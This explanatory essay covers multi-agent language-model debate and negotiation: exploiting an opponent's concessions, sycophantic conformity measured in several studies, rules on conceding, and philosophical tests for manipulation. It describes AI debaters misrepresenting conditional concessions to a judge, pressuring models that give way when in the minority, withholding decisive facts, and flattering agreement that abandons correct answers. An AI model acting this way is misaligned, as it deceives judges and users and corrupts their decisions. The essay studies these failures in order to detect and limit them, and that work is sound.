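Questions can also reveal what A suspects. In *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (2024), a simulated human saw five questions from a learning system, worked out that the system held a false belief about the human, and chose examples to correct it. An opponent who worked out the same thing could reinforce the false belief instead. If A asks about helmet prices and then about subsidies, B can guess what A expects to hear. A would do better to also ask questions that test other hypotheses.

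When A can't ask B, it can hedge by keeping several hypotheses, as *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) recommends for robots that learn from people. For example, A could offer a subsidy together with an override switch. Suppose this combined offer succeeds 45% of the time if B puts either fairness or liberty first, and 25% of the time otherwise. Given A's estimates after the two remarks, it would succeed about 37% of the time, slightly more often than either the subsidy alone or the general argument. However, a combined offer can also give B more to attack.

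The general argument remains a strong alternative even when A knows a lot about B. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), evaluators compared assistants' replies written with and without a profile of the user. They preferred the reply written without it in 62.5% of comparisons when they could not see the user's true profile, and in 54.8% when they could. Replies that became much shorter when the assistant had a profile tended to do worse, which suggests that some assistants left out useful content to fit the user. If A fits its case to B, it should keep its best evidence on road deaths in the speech.

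## How are concessions exploited, and do debaters concede too easily?

Suppose agent B says that speed limiters would be acceptable if the state paid for them. This concession enters B's commitment store, so agent A can use it as a premise. It narrows the dispute, because the two agents no longer need to argue about limiters that cost drivers nothing. It also suggests that B puts fairness first.

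B can retract the remark, which removes it from the store. But retraction doesn't erase what A has learned about B, and a judge may remember the remark too.

### Misusing a conditional concession

Write s for "the state pays for limiters" and c for "compulsory limiters are acceptable". B's remark commits it to

s → c

which means "if s, then c". It does not commit B to c. The table shows four ways in which A might use the remark.

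| What A says next | Commitment that A attributes to B | What A has changed |
|---|---|---|
| "My opponent accepts limiters." | c | A has dropped the condition |
| "My opponent accepts any device that overrules drivers, if it is free." | Every such device is acceptable if the state pays | A has widened the point from limiters to a whole class of devices |
| "My opponent has given up its case." | B no longer opposes compulsory limiters | A has presented a conditional concession to the judge as surrender |
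| "I now propose that the state pay. My opponent would accept that." | s → c | Nothing |

B never conceded c, so it can't repair the first misuse by retracting c. It has to dispute A's account instead. If B says "I do not accept limiters", a judge who has read the transcript quickly may think B has changed its mind. If B explains the condition again, it has fewer words left for its own case.

The second misuse is harder to spot because A keeps the condition. B might accept a free limiter but still object to a free device that records where people drive. The first misuse makes the third more likely to work, because a judge who has forgotten the condition is more likely to believe that B has surrendered.

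In the fair use, A meets the condition by changing its proposal so that the state pays, and c then follows from what B has said. B can accept limiters on those terms, argue that the state would never really pay, or retract s → c. A now also has to defend the public expense.

If B can freely retract its concession after A has changed its proposal, A has made the change for nothing. But if debaters can never retract, a careful one will avoid conceding anything. One compromise would let B retract but require it to give a reason and drop any claims that depended on the concession.

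### Giving up correct answers

A concession tells a judge something only if debaters concede good points more often than bad ones. The judge should multiply the odds that a point is sound by

P(concede | sound) / P(concede | unsound)

Suppose B concedes 60% of sound points and 10% of unsound ones. B is then six times as likely to concede a sound point as an unsound one, so a judge who began with even odds should be 86% confident that a point is sound after B concedes it. If B concedes 90% of sound points and 75% of unsound ones, the ratio is only 1.2, and the judge's confidence should rise to just 55%. These numbers are illustrative, but some real models do agree too readily, like the debater in the second case.

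*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang et al., 2025) defines inter-agent sycophancy as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A debater's job is to keep a correct answer when others disagree, and a judge's is to assess the answers independently.

The study tested two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Over five rounds, each debater chose its own answer, read the others' reasons and could revise its answer. In half the set-ups, a Qwen judge then picked one of the debaters' answers.

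Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, looks only at questions on which the debaters first disagree and at least one of them is right. It is the share of these questions on which the group fails to agree unanimously on the right answer, or on which the judge picks a wrong one. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and a group without a judge ends up unanimously right on 40, unanimously wrong on 35 and still divided on 25. The rate is 60%, which includes the 25 divided cases even though someone may have held on to the right answer in them.

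| Questions | Debaters | Best model alone | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse, no judge | Accuracy with judge | Collapse with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | Two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% | 63% | 71.1% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen and Llama | 66.5% | 65.8% | 55% | 72.3% | 42% |
| MMLU-Pro | Three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% | 32% | 72.8% | 36% |
| CommonsenseQA | Two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% | 82% | 86.7% | 41% |
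| CommonsenseQA | Qwen and Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% | 80% | 86.5% | 36% |
| CommonsenseQA | Three Qwen | 85.5% | 85.6% | 43% | 86.1% | 50% |

Pairs without a judge did worst, and on CommonsenseQA they did worse than Qwen alone. Deadlock may explain some of this, since two debaters who still disagree have no majority. With a judge, every group in the table beat the best single model. But when only one of two debaters was right, the Qwen judge was wrong in 36–46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

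Yao and colleagues measured how often each debater abandoned a correct answer, to find out whether debaters were giving in. They also had GPT-5-mini rate, from 0 to 100, how far each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. The two measures correlated at 0.90 on CommonsenseQA. However, they partly overlap, because the rating instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for answers that changed to match the others.

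Yao and colleagues also wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that disagrees readily to a "peacemaker" that puts agreement first. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do badly. They recommend mixing the two types, which fits many of their best results. But when Qwen debated Llama on CommonsenseQA, two troublemakers did best, and even that pair scored 82.1%, below the 85.5% Qwen scored alone. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way made little difference.

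*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the accuracy of majority votes taken before and after debate. The debaters were in groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, a more academic test, a group of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, even though the stronger model was in the majority. But on school mathematics, debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups.

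Overall, more answers changed from correct to incorrect than the other way round. Debaters were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it, though the rate varied by model and task.

Wynn and colleagues tried to fix this by telling each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and that it should maximise its total. They drew on earlier studies which found that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in what they say about political facts. The prompt did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, which became more frequent in many cases.

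This failure may reflect reasonable deference rather than sycophancy. A reward can get survey respondents to give an answer they know but would prefer not to give, but a debater in the minority may not know whether it is right, and the others' disagreement gives it reason to doubt itself. If the others are usually right, following them earns a higher reward. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how reliable the others are and check whether the debater defers less to unreliable ones.

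### Agreement among copies

Deferring to others makes less sense when they are copies of the same model, because copies tend to share mistakes. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on difficult mathematics and science questions. Each team consisted of ten copies of one model and had three rounds.

Unlike the others, their experiment includes a control in which some agents received the same instruction to revise their answers but saw only their own previous answer. This separates the effect of reading other agents' arguments from the effect of thinking again. In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems.

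Debate was no more accurate than revising alone, and sometimes less accurate. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Agents adopted the team's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time and abandoned up to 70% of their correct answers after reading the others' reasoning. Conformity was high even when each agent saw only two others.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that at least one agent often had the right answer when the team voted for a wrong one. The gap between how often any agent was right and how often the vote was right reached 32.3 percentage points. The correct answers may have been guesses rather than knowledge that the team discarded. On a question with four options, ten agents guessing independently would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time.

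These results may depend on the models' small size or on how much they reason before answering. Yao and colleagues turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning. *CRAwDAD* (2025) tested Qwen3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on questions about cause and effect, and found that debate after an initial disagreement improved answers far more often than it worsened them. But Qwen3's longer, more direct arguments could still look more convincing to a non-expert when they were wrong.

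### Giving ground in negotiation

A negotiator concedes too early if it gives something up before it needs to, or without getting enough back. The informed sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study often got little in return for their concessions. Other work from 2026 examines whether models concede too early because their training has made them agreeable.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. The first agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, while the other agent's values were the reverse. If the first agent receives x units of the first good and y of the second, their combined score is

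2x + y + (100 − x) + 2(100 − y) = 300 + x − y

The best deal gives each agent all of the good it values more, for a total of 400. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two Llama models negotiated freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75% and 76%. Requiring offers in a fixed format left the weaker model at about 76% and raised the stronger one to about 84%.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that agreeable models may settle too soon or choose an even split because it sounds fair, but they say they did not test this explanation. Their efficiency score alone could not test it, because any deal with x = y scores 75%, whether an agent keeps 10 units of each good or 50. The score shows that the agents missed useful trades, but not that either one gave too much away.

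Studies of tone give clearer evidence that models concede for bad reasons. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language-model sellers conceded more to buyers prompted to be angry, although the economic terms were the same. Angry buyers also reached fewer deals, so anger did not reliably benefit them. In the refund negotiations in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents prompted to be highly agreeable had conceded more than 40% from their first proposal by the final turns, while disagreeable agents stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports "irrational concessions" even without a personality prompt, especially in smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

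However, an agent can make concessions without being close to agreement. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that GPT-4o agents prompted to be disagreeable moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations but accepted a deal in only 1%. Similarly, if B has granted several smaller points, A should not assume that B is about to change sides.

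Generous offers can also be useful. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that language models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more offers rejected. Groups of models and groups of people achieved similar total gains. A debater that wants a joint answer might reasonably concede early to make agreement more likely, but one that has to convince a judge doesn't benefit from its opponent's goodwill in this way.

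### A rule against conceding

A developer can stop debaters from conceding by forbidding it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and was told it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement".

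The wording seems to allow smaller concessions. B could perhaps grant that limiters save lives while still opposing them. The same team's earlier prompt in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) told debaters only to argue their stance until the end.

Judges chose a statement before and after reading a debate. For comparison, other people questioned a single adviser that argued for one of the statements. The AI judges in this table were not told what to believe beforehand.

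| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
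| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people, but the benefit can't be attributed to the ban on conceding, because the single adviser had the same ban. The two groups of people also started ten points apart, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The larger AI judges had less to gain, since they probably knew many of the facts already. When the researchers gave AI judges a true or false belief in advance, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not of the other three large models.

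The ban applied only to the debaters, so the judges could still give in to each other. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Requiring a consensus increased conformity. In panels of three copies, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answer under this requirement, compared with 25.1% without it.

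Banning concessions ensures that the judge hears a sustained case for each side, even if one debater finds the other convincing. It also gives an opponent fewer concessions to distort. But the judge loses a clue about which side is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models had to argue for assigned claims, some of them false. When the other party disagreed, the models succeeded in 71% of cases if they did not concede and 8% if they did.

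Those concessions were concentrated on the false claims. About a fifth were in the model's first message, which suggests the model was sometimes being candid rather than giving in under questioning. GPT-5 seems to have conceded less than GPT-4.5, perhaps because it followed instructions more strictly. Newer models may therefore obey a ban on conceding more reliably, in which case a judge would learn nothing from their refusal to concede.

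### A rule to adopt valid points

The opposite rule is for debaters to agree with whatever the other side gets right. It is part of ColMAD, a method from *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Debaters start from different answers but try to give the judge missing evidence rather than win. Chen and colleagues compare this to an inquiry in dialogue theory, and competitive debate to a persuasion dialogue.

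Six pairs of models debated to find mistakes in GPT-4's answers. The score, F2, counts a missed mistake more heavily than a false alarm. In four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. Debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements or made overconfident claims. When the instructions favoured consensus, the stronger debater often gave up a correct judgement, and the result was close to the average of the two models. ColMAD was the only method that beat the stronger model on average.

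ColMAD's results can't be attributed entirely to the adopt-valid-points rule either, because the method also checks quotations, makes debaters look for weaknesses in their own claims and has them state how confident they are. Chen and colleagues support the method with a mathematical ranking of the three kinds of debate, but the comparison is uneven because it uses the worst stable outcome for competitive debate and the best one for the other two. They acknowledge that competitive debate can be informative in practice.

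Accepting an opponent's valid points helps keep the debate a shared search for an answer. If B agrees that limiters save lives, the judge can concentrate on who should pay for them. B is less free to press its side, but can be more candid about A's case. The rule works only if B distinguishes good points from bad ones. The experiments on sycophancy give reason to doubt that every model will, and a model told to agree with correct points could end up agreeing with incorrect ones too.

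The rule also assumes that the opponent follows it. Both debaters in ColMAD have the same instructions, so the results don't show what happens when B concedes openly and A is trying to win. A could then easily distort B's conditional remarks. Checking quotations word for word would not fully protect B, because A could quote "limiters would be acceptable" accurately and leave out "if the state paid". The check would have to cover the whole sentence, including its condition.

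## When does using an opponent's commitments stop being honest argument?

A debater can exploit an opponent's values without misquoting anyone. Suppose agent A works out that agent B opposes speed limiters because B puts fairness first. A has no interest in fairness, but it builds its whole case around poorer drivers because that will persuade B. Everything A says may be true, but B might still object if it knew how A chose its arguments.

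### Arguing from the other side's premises

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke listed four ways of winning someone's agreement. The first is to cite an authority whom the other person would be ashamed to contradict. The second is to demand that they accept a proof or produce a better one. The third is to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions", which people already called *argumentum ad hominem*. Today the phrase usually means an attack on an opponent's character. The fourth is to offer proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

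Locke thought that pressing people with their own principles proves too little, because showing that someone else is wrong does not show that the speaker is right. He didn't call the practice dishonest, but he thought that only proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability really teach anyone anything.

Suppose B opposes compulsory limiters, supported compulsory cycle helmets in an earlier debate, and accepts that any reason for compulsory helmets is also a reason for compulsory limiters. A points out that these commitments conflict. B can resolve the conflict in three ways:

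| What B gives up | Where that leaves limiters |
|---|---|
| Its opposition to limiters | They follow from B's other commitments |
| Its support for helmets | B can go on opposing them |
| The link between helmets and limiters | B can go on opposing them, if it can name a relevant difference |

A's conclusion follows in only one of these cases, and even then it is only as well supported as B's view about helmets.

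Socrates argued in a similar way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) describes his method, the elenchus, in which someone states a thesis he claims to know and Socrates questions him about it. The entry's example is the cross-examination of Meletus, one of Socrates's accusers, in Plato's *Apology*. Meletus claims that Socrates believes in no gods, although he stated in his own charge that Socrates believes in spiritual things. He then agrees that whoever believes in spiritual things believes in spirits, and that spirits are gods or the children of gods. Meletus has contradicted himself, but the exchange doesn't establish what Socrates believes.

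Scholars disagree about how much Socrates' method, the elenchus, can prove. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Gregory Vlastos reads it as an adversarial method by which Socrates claims to prove a moral thesis false. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, is that the premises have no authority beyond the other person's agreement. Hugh Benson argues that the method may show only that the other person is confused. Vlastos answers that Socrates has grounds for keeping beliefs that he has tested often and never seen refuted. In the London Review of Books' *Plato's Philosopher*, Donald Davidson calls it a small paradox that Plato's early dialogues make dogmatic claims their method cannot support. But he also thinks that Plato later regained confidence in the elenchus, in a refined form, as a way to reach the truth.

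If Vlastos is right, a premise gains some support when many different opponents have tried and failed to refute it. B's acceptance of a premise in one debate is much weaker evidence, particularly if A and B are copies of the same model and share its mistakes.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1997) asked when a speaker may use premises that only the listener holds. He wanted to know how people of different faiths could all support a constitutional democracy. In what he calls reasoning from conjecture, a speaker starts from what they believe is another person's basic doctrine and tries to show that this person can still endorse a reasonable political view. For example, a secular speaker might suggest to a religious listener that tolerance is a limit God sets on human liberty. The speaker doesn't claim that God sets any limits, only that the listener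 could accept this one without giving up their religion.

Rawls allows reasoning from conjecture, which means arguing from what we believe are other people's basic doctrines, only if it is sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must openly explain their intentions and say that they do not assert the premises they are using. They should also be trying to clear up what they take to be a misunderstanding. *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) develops the idea and defends it against several objections, including the charge of insincerity.

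Rawls was writing about constitutions, but A could meet the same conditions in a debate about limiters in cars. A could say that it doesn't rank fairness first, that B seems to, and that a limiter paid for by the state would answer an objection based on fairness. B can then correct A if the guess about B's values is wrong.

### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups.

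On one type of account, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. If this means that reasoning plays no part, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, A could never manipulate B by argument, because an argument works only if B follows it. A more plausible version treats manipulation as hidden influence, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. B knows that A is trying to persuade it, but may not know that A chose the subsidy because of a model of B's values. Hidden influence can't be the whole explanation, though, because nagging someone or making them feel guilty can be manipulative, and people usually notice both.

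Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator knowingly presents bad reasons as good ones. On this view, A may appeal to fairness as long as fairness gives B a good reason to accept limiters. If A keeps B's attention on the free device so that B won't think about the running costs, A is tricking B even if it says nothing false.

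Philosophers who favour this account disagree about whose standards make a reason bad. Suppose A quotes a figure for the subsidy that it thinks is false but is actually correct. A has tried to manipulate B if a reason is bad whenever the speaker thinks it is, but not if the reason has to be bad in fact. Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal democratic persuasion are stricter than Rawls's, since they rule out any appeal to reasons the persuader does not accept. Under Dowding's conditions, a debater that doesn't care about fairness could never argue from it, even openly.

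A third approach counts some kinds of pressure as manipulation. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient agrees in order to stay on good terms, without being convinced that the drug is the best choice. A would put similar pressure on B if it warned in every turn that the judge will think B a hypocrite for refusing the subsidy.

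On Joel Rudinow's definition, this kind of pressure also plays on some supposed weakness in the target. Language models sometimes abandon correct answers just because other models disagree, and A could exploit this by repeating its claim until B gives way. Information about B's weaknesses is more dangerous than information about its values, because A can use B's concern for fairness to find a good reason, while B's tendency to give way is useful mainly when A has no good reason to offer.

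### The same distinction in research on AI

Researchers who study persuasion by AI systems mostly contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, but their definitions differ in ways that matter for A. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion relies on transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) uses a definition that requires the influence to be intentional and covert, and to exploit vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions.

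B is almost never fully aware of why A chose one argument over another. Read strictly, the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would therefore cover most arguments that A fits to B's values. The report acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence. A definition that also requires a vulnerability covers fewer cases, because caring about poorer drivers, unlike agreeing with whoever spoke last, is not a flaw in B's decision-making.

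*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that checking whether an influence bypasses reason does not reliably identify manipulation. The test fits the case of someone who prompts a model to make people feel guilty so that they donate to charity. But peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reasoning. The test can also be too broad, since people often accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and this is rarely manipulation. Relying on a rule of thumb can be rational if the rule tends to give the right answer. A therefore does nothing wrong by quoting official accident figures to a debater that trusts official figures, provided such figures are usually reliable.

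### Four tests for a debater

A debater doesn't need to settle which definition is correct. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify which feature of an influence prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. A debater can draw four features to check from the ideas above.

A's argument passes the disclosure test if B would have just as much reason to accept it after A explained why it chose that argument. For example, if A proposes a subsidy because B complained about the cost, explaining this gives B no less reason to accept. But suppose A keeps mentioning that B is the only one still objecting, because it has noticed that B gives way when in a minority. If A admitted this, B would have no reason left to agree.

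*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a medical example that would fail in the same way. A doctor wants a patient to refuse a treatment that 90% of patients survive, so he tells her that 10% die. The statement is true, but it works only because of its framing, and it would probably lose its effect if he explained why he framed it that way.

B might also reject a good offer because it resents A for profiling it. The test should therefore be whether the explanation would give B a good reason to change its mind, not whether B would actually change it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes the most dangerous and effective manipulation as the kind that people don't fully notice. The disclosure test is meant to catch that kind. It is worse at catching open pressure, which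 can work even when everyone sees it.

A passes the conditions test if it keeps the conditions that B attached to its concessions. A fails if it reports that B accepts limiters when B accepted them only if the state paid. It can also fail while repeating the condition accurately. Suppose A proposes that the state buy the limiters and recover the money from drivers through a yearly charge. The state would have paid, but a debater worried about poorer drivers obviously didn't mean that. A's opponent model helps A understand what would satisfy the condition as B meant it.

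The omission test asks whether A has left out a fact that B's own values make decisive. A fact is decisive for B if learning it would change which option B prefers. Suppose the state would pay for each limiter, but drivers would pay £60 a year for inspections, or £600 over ten years. B gives the lives saved a value of 5 and subtracts 1 for every £100 that poorer drivers have to pay. With the device free and no mention of inspections, B values the proposal at 5. With the inspections included, the value is

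5 − 6 = −1

so B would rather have no limiters. If B put liberty first and hardly cared about cost, the same fact would make little difference. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The persuaders in the MindGames experiments could win only by withholding facts of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar worry about policies that influence people just by giving them accurate information, since choosing which information to present might itself be manipulative. Debater A can't mention everything, but an accurate model of B shows it which facts matter most to B, so A has less excuse for leaving them out.

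Finally, the support test is whether A has given a reason for its conclusion or has only shown that B is inconsistent. The argument about cycle helmets fails this test. A can make the argument honestly, because contradictions are worth exposing, but A would be misleading the audience if it presented the contradiction as proof that limiters are a good idea. A could say instead that B's support for helmets weakens B's appeal to liberty, and that the case for limiters rests on the number of deaths they would prevent.

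### When the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to five arguments A might make, assuming that everything A says about road deaths and subsidies is true and that A knows about the inspection fee.

| A's argument | Survives disclosure | Keeps conditions | Includes decisive facts | Supports the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Limiters save lives, and the state would pay for the device and the inspections." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
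| "Limiters save lives, and the state would pay for the device." | No | In wording only | No | Yes, but incompletely |
| "You supported compulsory helmets, so you can't object to limiters." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You are the only one still objecting." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I care about poorer drivers as much as you do. Limiters save lives, and the state would pay for everything." | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

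The last argument is the hardest to judge if A doesn't really care about poorer drivers. It resembles another of Gorin's examples, in which a politician named Jones quotes Scripture to win religious voters, although he is very sceptical about religion. Gorin finds it plausible that Jones manipulates these voters, even though his strategy depends on their ability to reason. The voters conclude that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

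If Jones disclosed his real views, that reason would disappear. If A disclosed that it doesn't care about fairness, B would lose its reason to trust A as an ally, but B could still check the evidence on road deaths and the terms of the subsidy. The argument fails the disclosure test to the extent that B relies on A's supposed sincerity, and otherwise passes. A can fix this by dropping the first sentence, or by saying "if you care about poorer drivers", as Rawls's conditions would suggest. Dowding's conditions would still rule out the appeal to fairness.

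An argument that passes every test may still be dishonest. Gorin also imagines a man called James who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God, so James gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will end his life, which he does. Gorin considers this manipulation, even though the arguments engage Jacques's reasoning properly and would be just as strong if James admitted his motive. The four tests apply to what a debater says, so a sound argument made for a harmful purpose can pass them.

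### Partial advocates and assigned sides

One objection is that nobody expects an advocate to be impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, similar to one Marcia Baron defends, that manipulation is usually wrong but some kinds are not wrong at all in certain settings, such as misdirection in games and athletic contests. If two debaters have agreed to compete, it may be acceptable for A to set a trap for B, save its best point for the end, or leave B to find the weaknesses in A's case.

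This argument defends misleading the opponent better than it defends misleading the judge. A footballer who pretends to go left misleads a player who has agreed to be misled in that way, and the referee can still see what happened. When A misreports B's concession, it misleads the judge, who is not playing and whose decision depends on the transcript. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. A judge who wants to learn which side is right has not agreed to let A distort the evidence.

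The omission test conflicts most with advocacy, because it can require A to raise a fact that helps B. A reasonable compromise is to relax it when both debaters have the same information and B still has a turn to use it. If only A knows about the inspection fee, or if A speaks last, nobody else can correct the omission, so the test should apply in full. It should also apply when the debaters are trying to reach a joint answer, since neither then has a reason to hide anything. The conditions test needs no such exception, because A can argue as hard as it likes for limiters without changing what B said.

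Another objection is that sincerity makes little sense for a debater with an assigned side. A may have to defend limiters whether or not it would choose to, so it can't be sincere in the sense of believing its conclusion. But if everyone knows the sides are assigned, A's speeches mislead nobody about whether it believes that conclusion. A can still be sincere in smaller ways, by avoiding claims it has reason to think are false, reporting B's position accurately, and making clear when it is borrowing a premise from B.

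This defence depends on the judge knowing how the debate works. If a developer shows the judge only the transcript, the judge may take A's confidence as evidence for limiters, when it comes from A's instructions. The developer can prevent this by telling the judge that the sides were assigned.

### Debaters without beliefs

It may also be wrong to call a language model insincere, since it is unclear whether it believes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related problem with an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that change people's behaviour most. The algorithm may settle on designs that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately, although it has no human-like intentions.

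Philosophers could respond by denying that manipulation requires intent, or by concluding that the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. Some say instead that it manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. Michael Klenk's definition may suit language models better. He holds that a manipulator influences someone without regard for whether the method reveals any reasons to them. A related approach counts a system as manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

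Both ideas apply to how developers train persuaders. Mills writes that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". The same is true for a model rewarded mainly for how far it changes its listener's view, as ToMAP's was, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the view changed for a good reason. Models can also become less accurate when their instructions make them more persuasive, so a developer who rewards persuasion without checking accuracy is taking a foreseeable risk.

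The tests depend little on what A believes. A reader can apply the conditions test and the support test using only the transcript. For the omission test, the reader also needs to know which facts A had and what B values. Only the disclosure test depends on why A chose an argument, and A's own explanation may be unreliable.

A developer could get around this by writing the explanation and measuring its effect. Some judges would read A's argument on its own, and others would read it with a note explaining how it exploits what A knows about B. The loss from disclosure is

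L = P(accept | argument) − P(accept | argument and note)

Suppose 60% of judges accept the subsidy argument without a note and 55% accept it with one, so L is 5 percentage points. Suppose also that a note lowers acceptance of the claim that B is the only one still objecting from 60% to 20%, so L is 40 points. Some of each loss may come from judges who dislike profiling, however good the argument is. If the subsidy argument is sound, its 5-point loss is a rough estimate of this effect. The remaining 35 of the 40 points then suggest that the claim about B's isolation worked mainly because nobody had explained it. A real experiment would need several sound arguments for comparison.

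It is also unclear whether A can wrong B by manipulating it if B has no beliefs or choices of its own. But people may still act on the outcome of the debate, and if B gives up a good objection to limiters under pressure, those people will miss something they ought to have considered.
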